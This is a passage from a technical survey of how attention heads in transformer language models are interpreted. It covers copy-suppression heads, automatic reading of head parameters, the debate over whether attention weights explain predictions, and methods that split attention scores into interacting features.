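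This is strong evidence for the head's main role, though about a quarter of its effect remains unexplained. McDougall and colleagues also don't predict exactly when or how strongly the head acts, and they acknowledge that the idealised QK test doesn't fully reproduce the head's real attention.

Copy suppression can easily be mistaken for a more sophisticated mechanism, such as factual recall. *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (2025) lists the same head among those that earlier research had linked to factual answers when recalling a fact competes with copying from the prompt. If the prompt contains a false answer, the head can favor the true one by lowering the false answer's logit, without storing the fact.

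A head can also suppress what another head in the same layer copies, as in *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025). The two heads run in parallel, so the suppressing head doesn't receive the other's output and can't correct errors in response to it, which the GPT-2 head may do. The suppressing head seems to make small adjustments to the dominant copying head.

*Copying Before Suppression* (2026) warns that a head's output can decode to a name without that part of the output driving the model's answer. Decoding the output therefore can't establish that the head copies, which is a causal claim. The paper's main test replaces only the value vector at a name's first mention with that of another name. The head's effect should follow the new name if the head copies, and stay the same if it merely detects that some name repeats. The test fits the linear formula well because it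 changes one v_j and leaves that head's weights unchanged.

### Reading every head in a model

Studying one head this closely takes a lot of work, and a large model has thousands of heads. In *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, Elhelo and Geva (2024) used a method called MAPS to read OV tables automatically. They chose 20 relations, such as country to capital or verb to past tense, and collected pairs of single tokens for each. A head's score for a relation is the share of pairs in which the second token is among the top entries for the first, usually the top 10 or 25. They counted a head as implementing a relation if it scored at least 15%.

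To check these scores against behaviour, they gave six models short prompts such as "This is a document about England" and looked at which tokens each head promoted. In Llama 3.1 8B, the correlation between score and behaviour across heads was 0.95 for copying names and 0.85 for country to capital, but only 0.45 for linking a work to its location. For finding a word's last letter, it was 0.67 when the head could attend only to the word itself and 0.36 when it could attend to the whole prompt, so some heads apparently do different things depending on the context.

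Elhelo and Geva also removed the heads with the highest scores, up to 150 of them in most models, and tested whether the model could still answer questions about the relation. These are some of the accuracies for Pythia 12B:

| Relation | All heads | Without the relation's heads | Without random heads | Other tasks, without the relation's heads |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Country to capital | 0.97 | 0.00 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
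| Year to following year | 0.92 | 0.00 | 0.87 | 0.79 |
| Copying names | 1.00 | 0.24 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Adjective to comparative | 0.91 | 0.20 | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| Copying | 1.00 | 0.68 | 1.00 | 0.88 |

The heads that MAPS finds evidently matter for their relations. Removing the heads for capitals had a specific effect, since it did not change accuracy on other tasks, which was 0.89 beforehand. The effect was less specific for comparatives, where accuracy on other tasks fell from 0.92 to 0.63.

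Many heads implement several relations. In GPT-2 XL, 38% of the classified heads implemented relations from more than one of the four categories (knowledge, language, translation and simple algorithms), compared with 11% in Llama 3.1 70B. In the Llama models, heads in the same group often implement the same relations. Their shared values would explain this.

A list of 20 relations will miss most of what heads can do, so Elhelo and Geva ran a more open search. For each head, they took the 30 tokens whose embeddings W_OV stretches most, listed the top five entries for each token and asked GPT-4o to describe any pattern. GPT-4o found a pattern in 62% of the 2,224 heads of GPT-2 XL and Pythia 6.9B. The share was 60% to 96% in the middle and upper layers and 20% to 60% in the early and last ones. When people checked a sample, GPT-4o was right about whether there was a pattern in 80% of cases.

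The 62% measures how many heads have a recognisable theme, not how much of their behaviour anyone has explained. GPT-4o saw 150 of the about 2.5 billion entries in each table. MAPS also ignores W_QK, so it can indicate that a head would produce "Paris" after attending to "France", but not when the head attends to "France". It can't detect functions that can't be expressed as pairs of tokens, such as those that depend on position, which may be one reason early layers look so uninterpretable.

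Newer language models can do part of this analysis unprompted. In *Same Fix, Different Weights*, Kundu (2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5 the weights of three small transformers trained to predict characters in Python code, romanised Japanese and English, but withheld the embedding and unembedding matrices. Claude could compute anything from the weights but couldn't run the networks. In all 15 attempts, it multiplied out each head's QK and OV matrices and analysed their spectra. When asked which heads continue repeated sequences, it always included the correct one, but for the Python and English models it usually also named heads that hardly do this. It never found the Python model's strongest previous-token head, because it assumed that such heads must be in the first layer.

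Kundu asked Claude which language each of three networks had learned. Claude answered "English" in every attempt, which was right for only one network. The weights may well contain the necessary clues, since GPT-6 Astra identified the language in all six attempts on similar networks in the study Kundu was replicating.

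## Do attention weights show which tokens mattered?

The weights are the easiest part of a head's computation to look at. Many papers have shaded each word of a text by its weight and presented the resulting heat map as an explanation. The usual interpretation is that a dark word mattered, meaning that the prediction would have been different without it. Two papers in 2019 reached different conclusions about whether this interpretation is justified. The algebra of the head settles part of the dispute, and tests on current models help with the rest.

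### The dispute of 2019

*Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) mainly studied recurrent models, which are now rare. In these models, an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, reads the text in both directions and produces a hidden state for each word. A single attention layer takes a weighted average of these states, and a small classifier uses the average to predict, for example, whether a film review is positive.

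In "Attention is not Explanation", Jain and Wallace (2019) argued that attention weights should agree with other measures of importance if they explain predictions. They ranked the words of each text by weight, by the gradient of the prediction (how quickly it changes when the word's input changes slightly) and by how far the prediction moved when they deleted the word. They compared the rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones. On IMDb film reviews, the weights had an average τ of 0.37 with the gradients and about 0.30 with deletion. On newsgroup posts about hockey and baseball, no average exceeded 0.14.

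They also argued that different weights should produce different predictions. They shuffled the weights of each text 100 times, then searched for weights as different as possible from the originals that changed the predicted probability by at most 0.01. In many texts, shuffling barely changed the prediction, and the search found very different weights. For one negative review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the alternative ones highlighted "was", but the model gave a 0.01 probability of a positive review in both cases. Hospital records of patients with diabetes were an exception, probably because a few words in them determine the prediction.

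Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the correlations convincing but objected to the search for alternative attention weights. They argued that a second explanation doesn't make the first one false. They also objected that the search chose weights for each text separately and did not test whether a single model could produce them all. They therefore trained complete models, called adversaries, to match the original model's predictions with attention weights as different as possible from the original's.

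As a further check, they gave fixed weights to a simple network that processes each word without its context. If the weights mark informative words, this network should do well. The table gives F1 scores, which combine precision and recall and have a maximum of 1.

| Task | LSTM, learned weights | LSTM, equal weights | Simple network, LSTM's weights | Simple network, adversary's weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
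| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.753 | 0.503 |
| Anemia | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.931 | 0.932 |
| IMDb | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.905 | 0.700 |
| Short review sentences (SST) | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.824 | 0.592 |

On two news tasks, equal weights came within 0.01 of learned ones. Shuffling the weights there proves little, since the model hardly needs them.

On IMDb, one adversary scored 0.905, although its weights differed from the original model's by 0.615 out of a maximum of 0.69. So training can produce a model with nearly the same predictions and very different weights. On three of the four tasks, the simple network did much worse with the adversaries' weights than with the original model's, which is good evidence that ordinary training puts weight on informative words. But a word can be informative about the answer even if this particular LSTM didn't rely on it, so the test doesn't answer Jain and Wallace's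 question.

Adversarial attention weights may also be harder to find when the output is more complex. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports that the same training failed to produce different weights on question answering and inference tasks.

### Why many sets of weights give the same output

A two-class classifier reduces the averaged hidden state to a single number. The average IMDb review has 179 words, and its attention weights only have to add up to one and produce that number. These two constraints leave 177 independent ways to change the weights, so alternatives must exist. How different they can be depends on where the evidence is. If the LSTM has spread the sentiment of a review over all its hidden states, almost any weights will produce the same prediction, but if only a few words carry the evidence, as in the diabetes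 records, the weight has to stay on them.

The small head's values are also single numbers. At position 3, the weights are 0.063, 0.468 and 0.468, the values are 1, −1 and 0, and the result is −0.405. Position 3 has a weight of 0.468 on itself and contributes nothing. The weights 0, 0.405 and 0.595 give the same output, as do all weights of the form

(a, a + 0.405, 0.595 − 2a), for a between 0 and 0.2975

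The weight on position 3 could be anything from 0 to 0.595.

*On Identifiability in Transformers* (Brunner, Liu et al., 2019) proved the general result. If M is the matrix whose columns are the transformed hidden states W_OV x_1, ..., W_OV x_n, then weights a give the output M a. If M b = 0, the weights a + b give the same output. M has n columns but a rank of at most d_head, so there are at least n − d_head linearly independent choices of b. Requiring the entries of b to sum to zero, which keeps the total weight at one, removes at most one of these. Softmax weights are all positive, and they stay positive if the multiple of b added to them is small enough. So when more than d_head + 1 positions are visible, infinitely many sets of weights give the same output. At the end of a full context in gpt-oss-120b, a head's weights could vary in at least 131,007 independent directions without changing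 its output.

Brunner and colleagues proposed removing the part of the weights that has no effect on the output, and called the remainder effective attention. In BERT, this removed a peak of attention to separator tokens in the middle layers. But effective attention can misrepresent what a token contributes. For position 3 of the small head, the effective weights on positions 1, 2 and 3 are −0.202, 0.202 and 0. The zero for position 3 is correct, but position 1 appears to lower the output by 0.202 when it actually raises it by 0.063. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) proposes a different projection that keeps the weights a probability distribution.

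A more basic objection is that the head may be unable to produce the alternative weights. *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) counts only weights that the head's own queries and keys could generate. In the small head, positions 2 and 3 have the same key, so every query gives them equal weight. Only the original weights in the family above have that property. More generally, with the keys fixed, a query has d_head entries, and keeping the output the same imposes d_head conditions, so any small change to the query normally changes the output.

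Brunner's theorem therefore means that the output doesn't determine the weights, and that large differences between weights can have no effect on the output. It doesn't mean that the head could just as well have attended elsewhere.

### Weight times value

Position j adds A_ij W_OV x_j, the attention weight times the transformed hidden state, to the output. In *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) proposed measuring the length of this whole vector, and found that doing so considerably changed their interpretation of BERT.

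Clark and colleagues reported in 2019 that BERT's heads give very large weights to separators, commas and full stops. Kobayashi and colleagues ran the same 992 Wikipedia passages through the model and found that these tokens contribute little, because their transformed vectors are short where their weights are large. The rank correlation between weight and vector length was −0.69 for separators and −0.06 for ordinary tokens. This supports Clark and colleagues' guess that a head attends to a separator when it has nothing to collect, which resembles the behavior of attention sinks in later models.

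BERT also reduces the influence of common words by giving them shorter vectors rather than lower attention weights. A word's frequency rank had a correlation of 0.75 with the length of its vector, but only 0.06 with its attention weight.

They also tested the measure on a task with known answers. In a German–English translation model, they matched each English word to the German word with the largest weight, or with the longest weighted vector, and compared these matches with alignments made by people. In the best layer, the error rate was 29.8% with weights and 25.0% with vector lengths. An older statistical program, fast_align, had an error rate of 28.4%.

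Length ignores direction, and two long vectors can cancel. Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, instead measure how much of the output o_i a position accounts for in the output's own direction:

c_ij = o_i^T (A_ij W_OV x_j) / |o_i|²

These numbers add up to one over all visible positions, and a negative one means that the position works against the output. The four measures for position 3 of the small head are:

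| Attended position | Weight | Length of weighted vector | Effective attention | Contribution weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.063 | 0.063 | −0.202 | −0.16 |
| 2 | 0.468 | 0.468 | 0.202 | 1.16 |
| 3 | 0.468 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Position 3 affects the output even though the last three columns all give it a zero. If the mask also hid position 3 from itself, the weights on positions 1 and 2 would rise to 0.119 and 0.881, and the result would change from −0.405 to −0.762. Position 3 adds nothing to the sum, but it nearly halves the output by taking weight from position 2. So even for a single head, what a position adds can differ from how the output would change without it. Readers of heat maps usually want to know the second, which requires computing the weights again.

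### Positions are not words

Even a perfect measure of what mattered to one head would apply to hidden states, and after the first layer the hidden state at position j also depends on tokens at other positions. Brunner and colleagues used gradients to estimate how much of a hidden state in BERT depends on the token at its own position. The median share was 30.6% after the first layer, 14.4% after the sixth and 10.7% after the twelfth. In the last two layers, some other token had the largest share at 30% of positions. Even so, a linear map followed by a nearest-embedding search recovered 93% of tokens from the last layer. A heat map can therefore label a position with the correct token and still mislead readers about where the information at that position came from.

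The LSTM models of 2019 had the same problem, since a recurrent network mixes the words before the attention layer sees them. When Jain and Wallace replaced the LSTM with a layer that processes each word separately, the τ between weights and gradients on IMDb rose from 0.37 to about 0.65. Their other results are harder to apply to transformers. In their models, all information reached the classifier through one set of weights, while a transformer has many heads in many layers and a residual stream that carries information past each of them. Replacing one head's weights may barely change the output because other heads do similar work.

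Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, tried to trace the weights back to the input. Their method, attention rollout, averages the attention patterns of all heads in a layer into one matrix A, and mixes in the identity matrix I to represent the residual stream:

Â = 0.5 A + 0.5 I

Multiplying these matrices over all layers gives each input token a share of each final position. To calculate a share, this method multiplies the weights along each route from the token to that position, then adds the products. A variant, attention flow, treats the weights as pipe capacities and computes the maximum flow from each token.

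They trained a six-layer transformer without a causal mask to predict whether a missing verb is singular or plural, then replaced each input token in turn with an "unknown" marker to measure how much that token mattered. The table shows the average rank correlation between each method's scores and the results of this test over 2,000 sentences.

| Layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
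| Raw weights | 0.69 | 0.10 | −0.11 | −0.09 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Rollout | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Attention flow | 0.32 | 0.44 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.70 |

Raw weights become nearly useless after the first layer, as expected if mixing is the problem. But the first layer's raw weights, at 0.69, do almost as well as rollout through the whole network. On a version of BERT trained for sentiment, none of the three methods had a correlation with gradients above 0.14. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020) also criticised the evaluation for comparing rollout only with raw attention. Its own method traces relevance scores back from the prediction to each head and combines them with gradients, producing a separate heat map for each possible answer.

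Rollout ignores the value vectors and assumes that every layer keeps exactly half of the old hidden state. Causal models add another difficulty, as Abnar and Zuidema warned. If every layer of a model used the small head's attention pattern, two layers of rollout would trace position 3 back to positions 1, 2 and 3 with shares of 0.113, 0.348 and 0.539. About half of position 1's share comes through position 2, even though the first layer leaves position 2's hidden state unchanged because the two values cancel. Position 1 can attend only to itself, so it keeps any share that reaches it. After 32 layers, rollout assigns position 1 more than 99.9%, regardless of what the values contain.

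### How weights compare with other methods on current models

*Layer-wise Target Propagation* (Jantsch, Koh and colleagues, 2026) compared a range of methods for ranking input tokens by importance on Llama 3.1 8B. For each method, one test replaced the embeddings of the top-ranked tokens with zeros, which should make the correct answer much less likely. A second test replaced the embeddings of all the other tokens instead, which should leave the correct answer likely. The score is the difference between the two results, so higher is better.

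| Method | Factual completion | Question about a paragraph | Film review sentiment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random ranking | 8.56 | 1.75 | 1.49 |
| Mean attention weight | 19.21 | 72.40 | 11.53 |
| Attention rollout | 2.46 | 28.85 | 7.14 |
| Plain gradient | 10.80 | −3.27 | 0.06 |
| Integrated gradients | 14.57 | 61.61 | 11.12 |
| Layer-wise target propagation | 28.09 | 74.78 | 30.17 |

Integrated gradients average the gradient over a path of inputs. Layer-wise target propagation, the group's own method, traces the correct token's output direction back through the model. It includes the routes through queries and keys, which holding the attention weights fixed leaves out.

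Raw weights do surprisingly well here, beating both gradient methods on all three tasks. Plain gradients are worse than random on two of them. This weakens one of the 2019 arguments against attention weights, that they disagree with gradients, because the disagreement matters only if gradients are the better guide. Jain and Wallace had themselves warned against treating gradients as the truth. Rollout performs much worse than the raw weights it is meant to correct, probably for the reason the small example illustrates.

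The ranking of methods varies across models and languages. *ICE* (2026) evaluated seven models in six languages. Attention scored lower than gradients for faithfulness with LFM2 in French (59.6% versus 73.4%), but higher with Qwen in German (82.7% versus 80.4%).

Cunningham and Muça Cirone compared attention weights with measures that include the value vectors. In four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, they set the value vectors of the highest- or lowest-ranked tokens, excluding sink tokens, to zero in every layer and measured the change in perplexity. Raw weights gave the worst rankings, multiplying the weights by vector length helped, and including direction helped most. This test favours measures built from value vectors, so it is weaker evidence about the effect of deleting words.

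Raw weights are a much better guide when sinks are left out. In Llama 3.1 8B, a token's weight explains 45% of the variance in its contribution weight if the first token is excluded, but only 5.5% if it is included. Mudarisov and colleagues found a reason for this. In models from the Llama, Gemma and Mistral families, all the value vectors within a head except the sink's have nearly the same length, so ranking ordinary tokens by weight gives similar results to ranking them by weighted length. The tests by Jantsch and colleagues also excluded special tokens or ranked only the words of the paragraph or review, which probably improved the results for raw weights.

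Raw weights are therefore good enough for finding the part of a prompt that an answer draws on, if the sink is excluded. They score 72.40 on the paragraph task, close to the best method's 74.78, and need almost no extra computation because the model already produces them.

### Where raw weights fall short

Averaging over heads is less safe, because it counts a head that has no influence on the answer as much as one that decides it. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, cite earlier results in which attention was accurate for some models and highly inaccurate for others. Their remedy is to learn one coefficient per head:

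score of a passage = θ_1 × (weight from head 1) + θ_2 × (weight from head 2) + ...

They deleted random parts of many training prompts, measured how the probability of the model's response changed, and chose the coefficients that best predicted these changes. The method needs no deletions on new prompts, yet it performed about as well as methods that make many deletions for each prompt. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Structure-Aware Numerical Reasoning in LLaMA 3.1 8B* (2026) multiplies each attention weight by the length of the value vector and by the head's measured effect on the answer.

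Weights also can't show whether a token made an answer more or less likely, because they are never negative. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) tested whether one model's explanations hold for another, using yes-or-no questions about a passage. The models' agreement about the effects of deleting text fell from 0.451 for whole sentences to 0.168 for single words, while the agreement between their attention weights hardly changed. The models mostly agreed on how far a deletion moved the hidden state, but not on whether the move was towards yes or no. Similar attention weights are therefore poor evidence that two models reach an answer for the same reasons.

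*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) used prompts that told a model not to use a particular word. Among the prompts where the model was otherwise very likely to say the word, the forbidden word received 1.1% of the attention when the model disobeyed and 1.2% when it obeyed. The words "Do not" received 0.6% in both cases. These are averages over heads and layers, so they could hide a few heads that behave differently, but a heat map of the averages would look the same whether or not the model obeyed.

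Interventions show more directly which tokens mattered, but they take more computation. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) notes that value zeroing, which blanks out one token's representation at a time, requires many runs of the model. For a long prompt, a sensible compromise is to use the attention weights to choose a few candidate passages, then delete each one and see whether the answer changes.

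## Which features make a head attend where it does?

A head's scores determine where it attends, and each score is bilinear in two hidden states, one on the query side and one on the key side. If a researcher can write both states as sums of recognisable features, the score is a sum of contributions from pairs of features, one from each state. These contributions can explain why a head attended to a passage, whereas deleting the passage can show only that an answer depended on it.

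### Splitting a score into pairs

Suppose each hidden state is a sum of features plus a remainder:

x_i = f_1(x_i) d_1 + f_2(x_i) d_2 + ... + e_i

The vector d_a is the direction of feature a, the number f_a(x_i) is its activation at position i (zero if the feature is absent), and e_i is whatever the features miss. Substituting this into the score for both positions gives

s_ij = [sum over all pairs a, b of f_a(x_i) f_b(x_j) M_ab] + [terms that contain e_i or e_j]

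M_ab = d_a^T W_QK d_b / sqrt(d_head)

The coefficient M_ab depends only on the weights, so a researcher can compute it once for each head, while the activations depend on the text. In a model with query and key biases, the full expansion in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) has further terms in which a bias replaces a feature on one side or both.

Features usually come from a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to reconstruct hidden states. Its encoder computes an activation for each feature, typically by projecting the hidden state onto a direction and setting negative results to zero. Its decoder adds up the directions d_a, each multiplied by its feature's activation. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises having many features active at once. There are usually far more features than entries in the hidden state. Researchers label a feature by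 reading the texts that activate it most, so a label such as "first name" is an interpretation.

A dictionary of 10,000 features has 100 million pairs per head, but if 50 features are active at each position, a score has only 2,500 pair terms, and many of those may be tiny. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026), which uses crosscoders, a relative of sparse autoencoders, plots the coefficients and finds them quite sparse, with one pair much stronger than any other.

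A feature on the query side affects the attention score only when there is a matching feature on the key side, and vice versa. In their small language model, Bushnaq and colleagues found a query component that responds strongly to forms of "to be". It has no causal importance on some of these words, and they infer that it matters only when a matching key component is present earlier in the text.

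The small head shows what the remainder can do. Take the features d_1 = (1, 0) and d_2 = (0, 1). The only non-zero coefficient is M_12 = 2. Suppose an autoencoder reconstructs x_3 = (1, 1) as 0.9 d_1 + 0.8 d_2, leaving a remainder of (0.1, 0.2). The score of position 3 on itself then has four parts:

| Query side | Key side | Contribution |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Feature 1 | Feature 2 | 0.9 × 0.8 × 2 = 1.44 |
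| Feature 1 | Remainder | 0.9 × 0.2 × 2 = 0.36 |
| Remainder | Feature 2 | 0.1 × 0.8 × 2 = 0.16 |
| Remainder | Remainder | 0.1 × 0.2 × 2 = 0.04 |

They add up to 2, as they should. The reconstruction misses 10% of one entry and 20% of the other, and these errors compound, so it misses 28% of the score.

The explanation also depends on the dictionary. If the dictionary contains d_3 = (1, 1), the autoencoder may represent x_3 by that feature alone, and the whole score then comes from feature 3 matching itself. Both explanations give the score exactly. Which is better depends on the directions the model uses, and we can't determine those from the arithmetic of a score.

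### Aunt Sally

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, applied this method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models. They wanted to explain attention patterns, which their earlier graphs had held fixed. Given the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Haiku continues with "Sally". The old graph for this prompt had a strong edge from the first "Sally" to the output. This showed that the model said "Sally" because it attended to the earlier "Sally", but not why it attended there.

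Their method first finds the heads responsible for an edge in the graph. Take a source feature with direction d_s at position j and a target feature with direction d_t at position i, one layer later. The contribution of head h to the edge, which they call its head loading, is

(activation of source) × (activation of target) × d_t^T W_OV^h d_s × A_ij^h

For heads with high loadings, they list the feature pairs by the size of their contribution to the score. They trained sparse autoencoders on the residual stream at every layer, so that each edge passes through only one attention layer. Otherwise, the number of possible chains of heads between two features would grow exponentially with the number of layers between them. The drawback is that an attribution through a feed-forward network may hold only for the particular prompt.

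A small set of heads carries "Sally" to the final "Aunt". Their scores are high for names in general and higher still for names of aunts and uncles. But the word "Sally" is not in itself the name of an aunt, so that information has to reach its position from the word before. Another group of heads brings it there. Their scores come mostly from "first name" features on the query side pairing with features for titles such as "Aunt" or "Mr." on the key side. (Together, the two groups form an induction mechanism, which continues a sequence that has occurred before.)

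To test the explanation, Kamath and colleagues changed the "name of aunt or uncle" features at "Sally" only where the chosen heads computed their scores, and left everything those heads could read through their values the same. With the features removed, Haiku stopped answering "Sally" and offered generic names for aunts instead. This is much better evidence than the list of pairs alone, because it shows that the answer depended on the match.

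They had to intervene on roughly 3% to 10% of the model's heads. They suspect that when one head stops attending, heads in later layers take over. In support of this, they needed to intervene on fewer than half as many heads when they froze the attention patterns of all the others.

Real attention scores usually have more than one cause. When the aunt is called "Mary Sue" and the prompt ends with "Aunt Mary", two pairs of features contribute to the score independently. A "Mary" feature on the query side pairs with a "token after Mary" feature on the key side, and features for the names of aunts and uncles pair with each other. The cross terms, such as "Mary" with "name of aunt or uncle", are weak, so the table of contributions has a rank of at least two and no single pair of directions could reproduce it. The query bias also pairs with general name features, so these heads attend somewhat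 more to names whatever the current token is.

### Correct answers and yellow bananas

Another prompt asks when World War II ended and offers (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. Haiku answers "B". Here too, the old graph had only an edge from the letter B to the answer. Pair terms show that the heads responsible for this edge respond to "correct answer" features on the key side. Part of the score comes from the query bias, which makes these heads always favour correct answers. Query features that indicate a multiple-choice question add to the score and strengthen this preference.

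Kamath and colleagues reduced the "correct answer" features on the tokens of option B and added them to those of A or C. They report that these experiments confirmed the mechanism. The graph suggests that the model marks 1945 as correct by combining features for 1945 with features for the end of the war. Beyond that, the remainder terms hide the inputs from other positions, and the trace stops where the factual knowledge should enter.

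The most surprising case is a yes-or-no question about whether the colour of a banana is yellow. Haiku answers "Yes", and "No" if the question says red. One would expect it to recall the colour of bananas and compare it with the colour in the question. Kamath and colleagues found no clear evidence of that. They found two sets of heads that can attend from the colour word back to "banana":

| | Yellow with banana | Red with banana | What the head writes |
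| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Concordance heads | raises the score | lowers the score | "plausible properties of things" |
| Discordance heads | lowers the score | raises the score | "discordant statements" |

The features that the heads read at "banana" include fairly generic features of nouns and don't explain why the answers differ. The answers differ because different heads attend to "banana". A graph with frozen attention shows which heads attend but can't explain why they do.

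On the yellow question, the researchers added a "red" feature and subtracted a "yellow" one on the query side of these heads. The concordance heads attended less to "banana", the discordance heads attended more, and the answer flipped to "No". Scaling the output of just one head of either kind could also flip an answer. Turning "No" into "Yes" took stronger steering than the reverse. Kamath and colleagues suggest that a statement has to pass several checks to count as correct, so one failed check is enough to reject it. Other explanations, such as a general bias towards "No", would also fit the result.

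The same heads also respond to sums. Haiku answers "Yes" to "18+5=23?" and "No" to "18+6=23?". At "23", a feature for numbers five apart pairs with the "5" or "6" in the question, with the same signs as in the banana example. Again, there was no clear evidence that the model first works out the sum.

Analyzing the weights without any features supports the same conclusion. The eigenvalues of W_QK skew positive in the concordance heads and negative in the discordance heads. O'Desky's theorem is consistent with this pattern because the theorem concerns only the symmetric part S.

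All of these findings come from a handful of prompts. Kamath and colleagues name each head for what it does on the prompt they are studying, and don't expect it to do only that on other prompts. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) describes an interactive tool that Anthropic has since built for examining a head over the full range of texts.

### Why did the other positions lose?

A high score doesn't guarantee a high weight, because softmax makes each weight depend on all the scores. In the multiple-choice question, "1945" might get the most weight because a "correct answer" feature raises its score, or because features for wrong answers lower the scores of the other two. The pair terms for "1945" alone aren't enough to tell which happened.

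For any one rival k, the algebra is easy. Subtracting one score from the other gives

s_ij − s_ik = [sum over all pairs a, b of f_a(x_i) (f_b(x_j) − f_b(x_k)) M_ab] + [remainder terms]

When the scores of two positions are compared, features that are equally active at both cancel out, and the remaining features explain why one position scores higher. But a long text contains thousands of other positions to compare against. Kamath and colleagues compute the terms for every position, including the negative terms, and still have to search by hand for the ones that mattered.

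Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, found one kind of rival automatically. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the output of each head in GPT-2 small and looked for rules that predict when an output feature is active. For each key feature, they computed a value score, which measures how much the output feature rises or falls when the head reads that key feature. If a key feature has a positive value score and a positive coefficient with some query feature, the two form a skip-gram rule. For example, one output feature in the first layer becomes active on "then" when "If" came earlier.

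An absence rule involves a distractor, a key feature that attracts the same query even more strongly but lowers the output feature. For example, one output feature is active on "com" after "://", at the end of a web address. If "twitter" also occurs in the text, it draws weight away from "://" and suppresses the feature. Someone who read only the texts that activate this feature most would easily miss the exception, because those texts don't include it.

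Friedman and colleagues found a distractor for most skip-gram features. Between 5% and 25% of the texts that fit a skip-gram rule also contained its distractor, and the output feature was less active in those texts on average. To check that the distractor was the cause, they put one to four copies of a word that triggers it in front of texts that fit the rule. The output feature's activation fell further with each added copy. They tried this only in the first layer, where each input feature corresponds closely to a token.

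They also found that, for most features, about 100 skip-gram rules predicted well whether the feature was active. Features in later layers needed more rules, and the rules fitted them less well. The test was fairly easy because it compared the 100 texts that activated the feature most strongly with 100 random texts where the activation was zero. It left out weak activations, where competition between positions probably matters most.

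The rules assume that one feature on each side decides the score, which the "Mary Sue" example contradicts. They also assume that the features that attract a head are the ones it passes on. Friedman and colleagues describe a possible exception, in which a head attends to the previous token because of its position and then copies whether that token is an adjective. Some output features depend on several attended tokens. For example, one in the first layer becomes more active the more often "games" appears.

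### Training a dictionary on the attention pattern

A standard sparse autoencoder has to reconstruct the whole hidden state, including directions that W_QK ignores. Even within queries and keys, many differences have almost no effect on the attention weights. For example, scores of −8 and −12 both give a weight of practically zero if another position has a score of 5.

Wynroe and Sharkey (2024), in *Decomposing the QK Circuit with Bilinear Sparse Dictionary Learning*, therefore changed the training target. They trained one dictionary for queries and one for keys, mainly to reproduce the model's attention patterns. They did this for three layers of GPT-2 small, with 2,400 features in each dictionary.

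They then had to decide which pairs matter. Picking the largest coefficients would be misleading, because a coefficient doesn't measure how active the two features usually are, and nothing in training keeps it small if the features never occur in the same text. So in a second round of training they learned a mask with one number for each pair and head, using a penalty that pushed most of these numbers to zero.

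With 2,400 features on each side and 12 heads in a layer, there are about 69 million entries. The mask removed more than 99.9% of them and left 25,000 to 51,000. Much of that reduction came from the 80% to 95% of features that had died during training, meaning they were never active. Among the surviving features, the mask removed 80% to 90% of the pairs. Still, the method needs few features. In a comment on their post, one of the researchers recalls that dictionaries trained to reconstruct queries and keys directly needed about 16,000 features to match the attention patterns comparably well.

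Replacing the real patterns with the reconstructed ones recovered nearly all of the performance that GPT-2 loses when its pattern is removed. But removing a single layer's pattern doesn't reduce performance much, so this is a weak test of the reconstruction.

Head 7 in layer 10, the copy-suppression head from the earlier section, was a better check. On a name-completion task, its strongest feature pair combines a key feature for names with a query feature for contexts where a name is likely to come next. This agrees with McDougall and colleagues' finding that the head responds to what the model is about to predict. The method also revealed a query feature that is active in a large share of texts and makes several heads attend to the beginning token. Attention sinks in GPT-2 may therefore depend partly on features of the current token, not only on biases.

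The researchers couldn't make sense of many other features and pairs. They thought their dictionaries were probably undertrained, and they didn't test the method on larger models.

### Comparing matches with mismatches

A researcher who already suspects what a head responds to doesn't need a dictionary. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, start with a property, such as being a fruit, and collect queries together with two sets of keys. The keys k⁺ match the query in this property and the keys k⁻ don't, while everything else stays the same on average. They then compute

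ΔC = average of q (k⁺)^T − average of q (k⁻)^T

Each average is a d_head × d_head table showing which query entries are associated with which key entries. Anything unrelated to the property appears equally in both tables and cancels when one is subtracted from the other.

Suppose the head dimension is 2. The first entry of each query and key is +1 or −1, depending on the property, and the second entry holds something unrelated. The product of the first entries is 1 in every matching pair and −1 in every mismatched pair. The other three products have the same averages in both sets, so ΔC has the rows [2, 0] and [0, 0]. Its rank is one, and its singular vectors on both the query and key sides point along the first entry, which encodes the property.

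In general, the singular vectors of ΔC give the directions that carry the property in queries and in keys. Lee and colleagues estimate the number of dimensions by counting the singular values needed to reach 99% of the matrix's squared Frobenius norm. This count can depend on an arbitrary choice of coordinates, because the change of coordinates G, which leaves every score the same, turns ΔC into G ΔC G^-1, which has the same exact rank but can have different singular values. The problem is smaller in models with RoPE, which restricts G.

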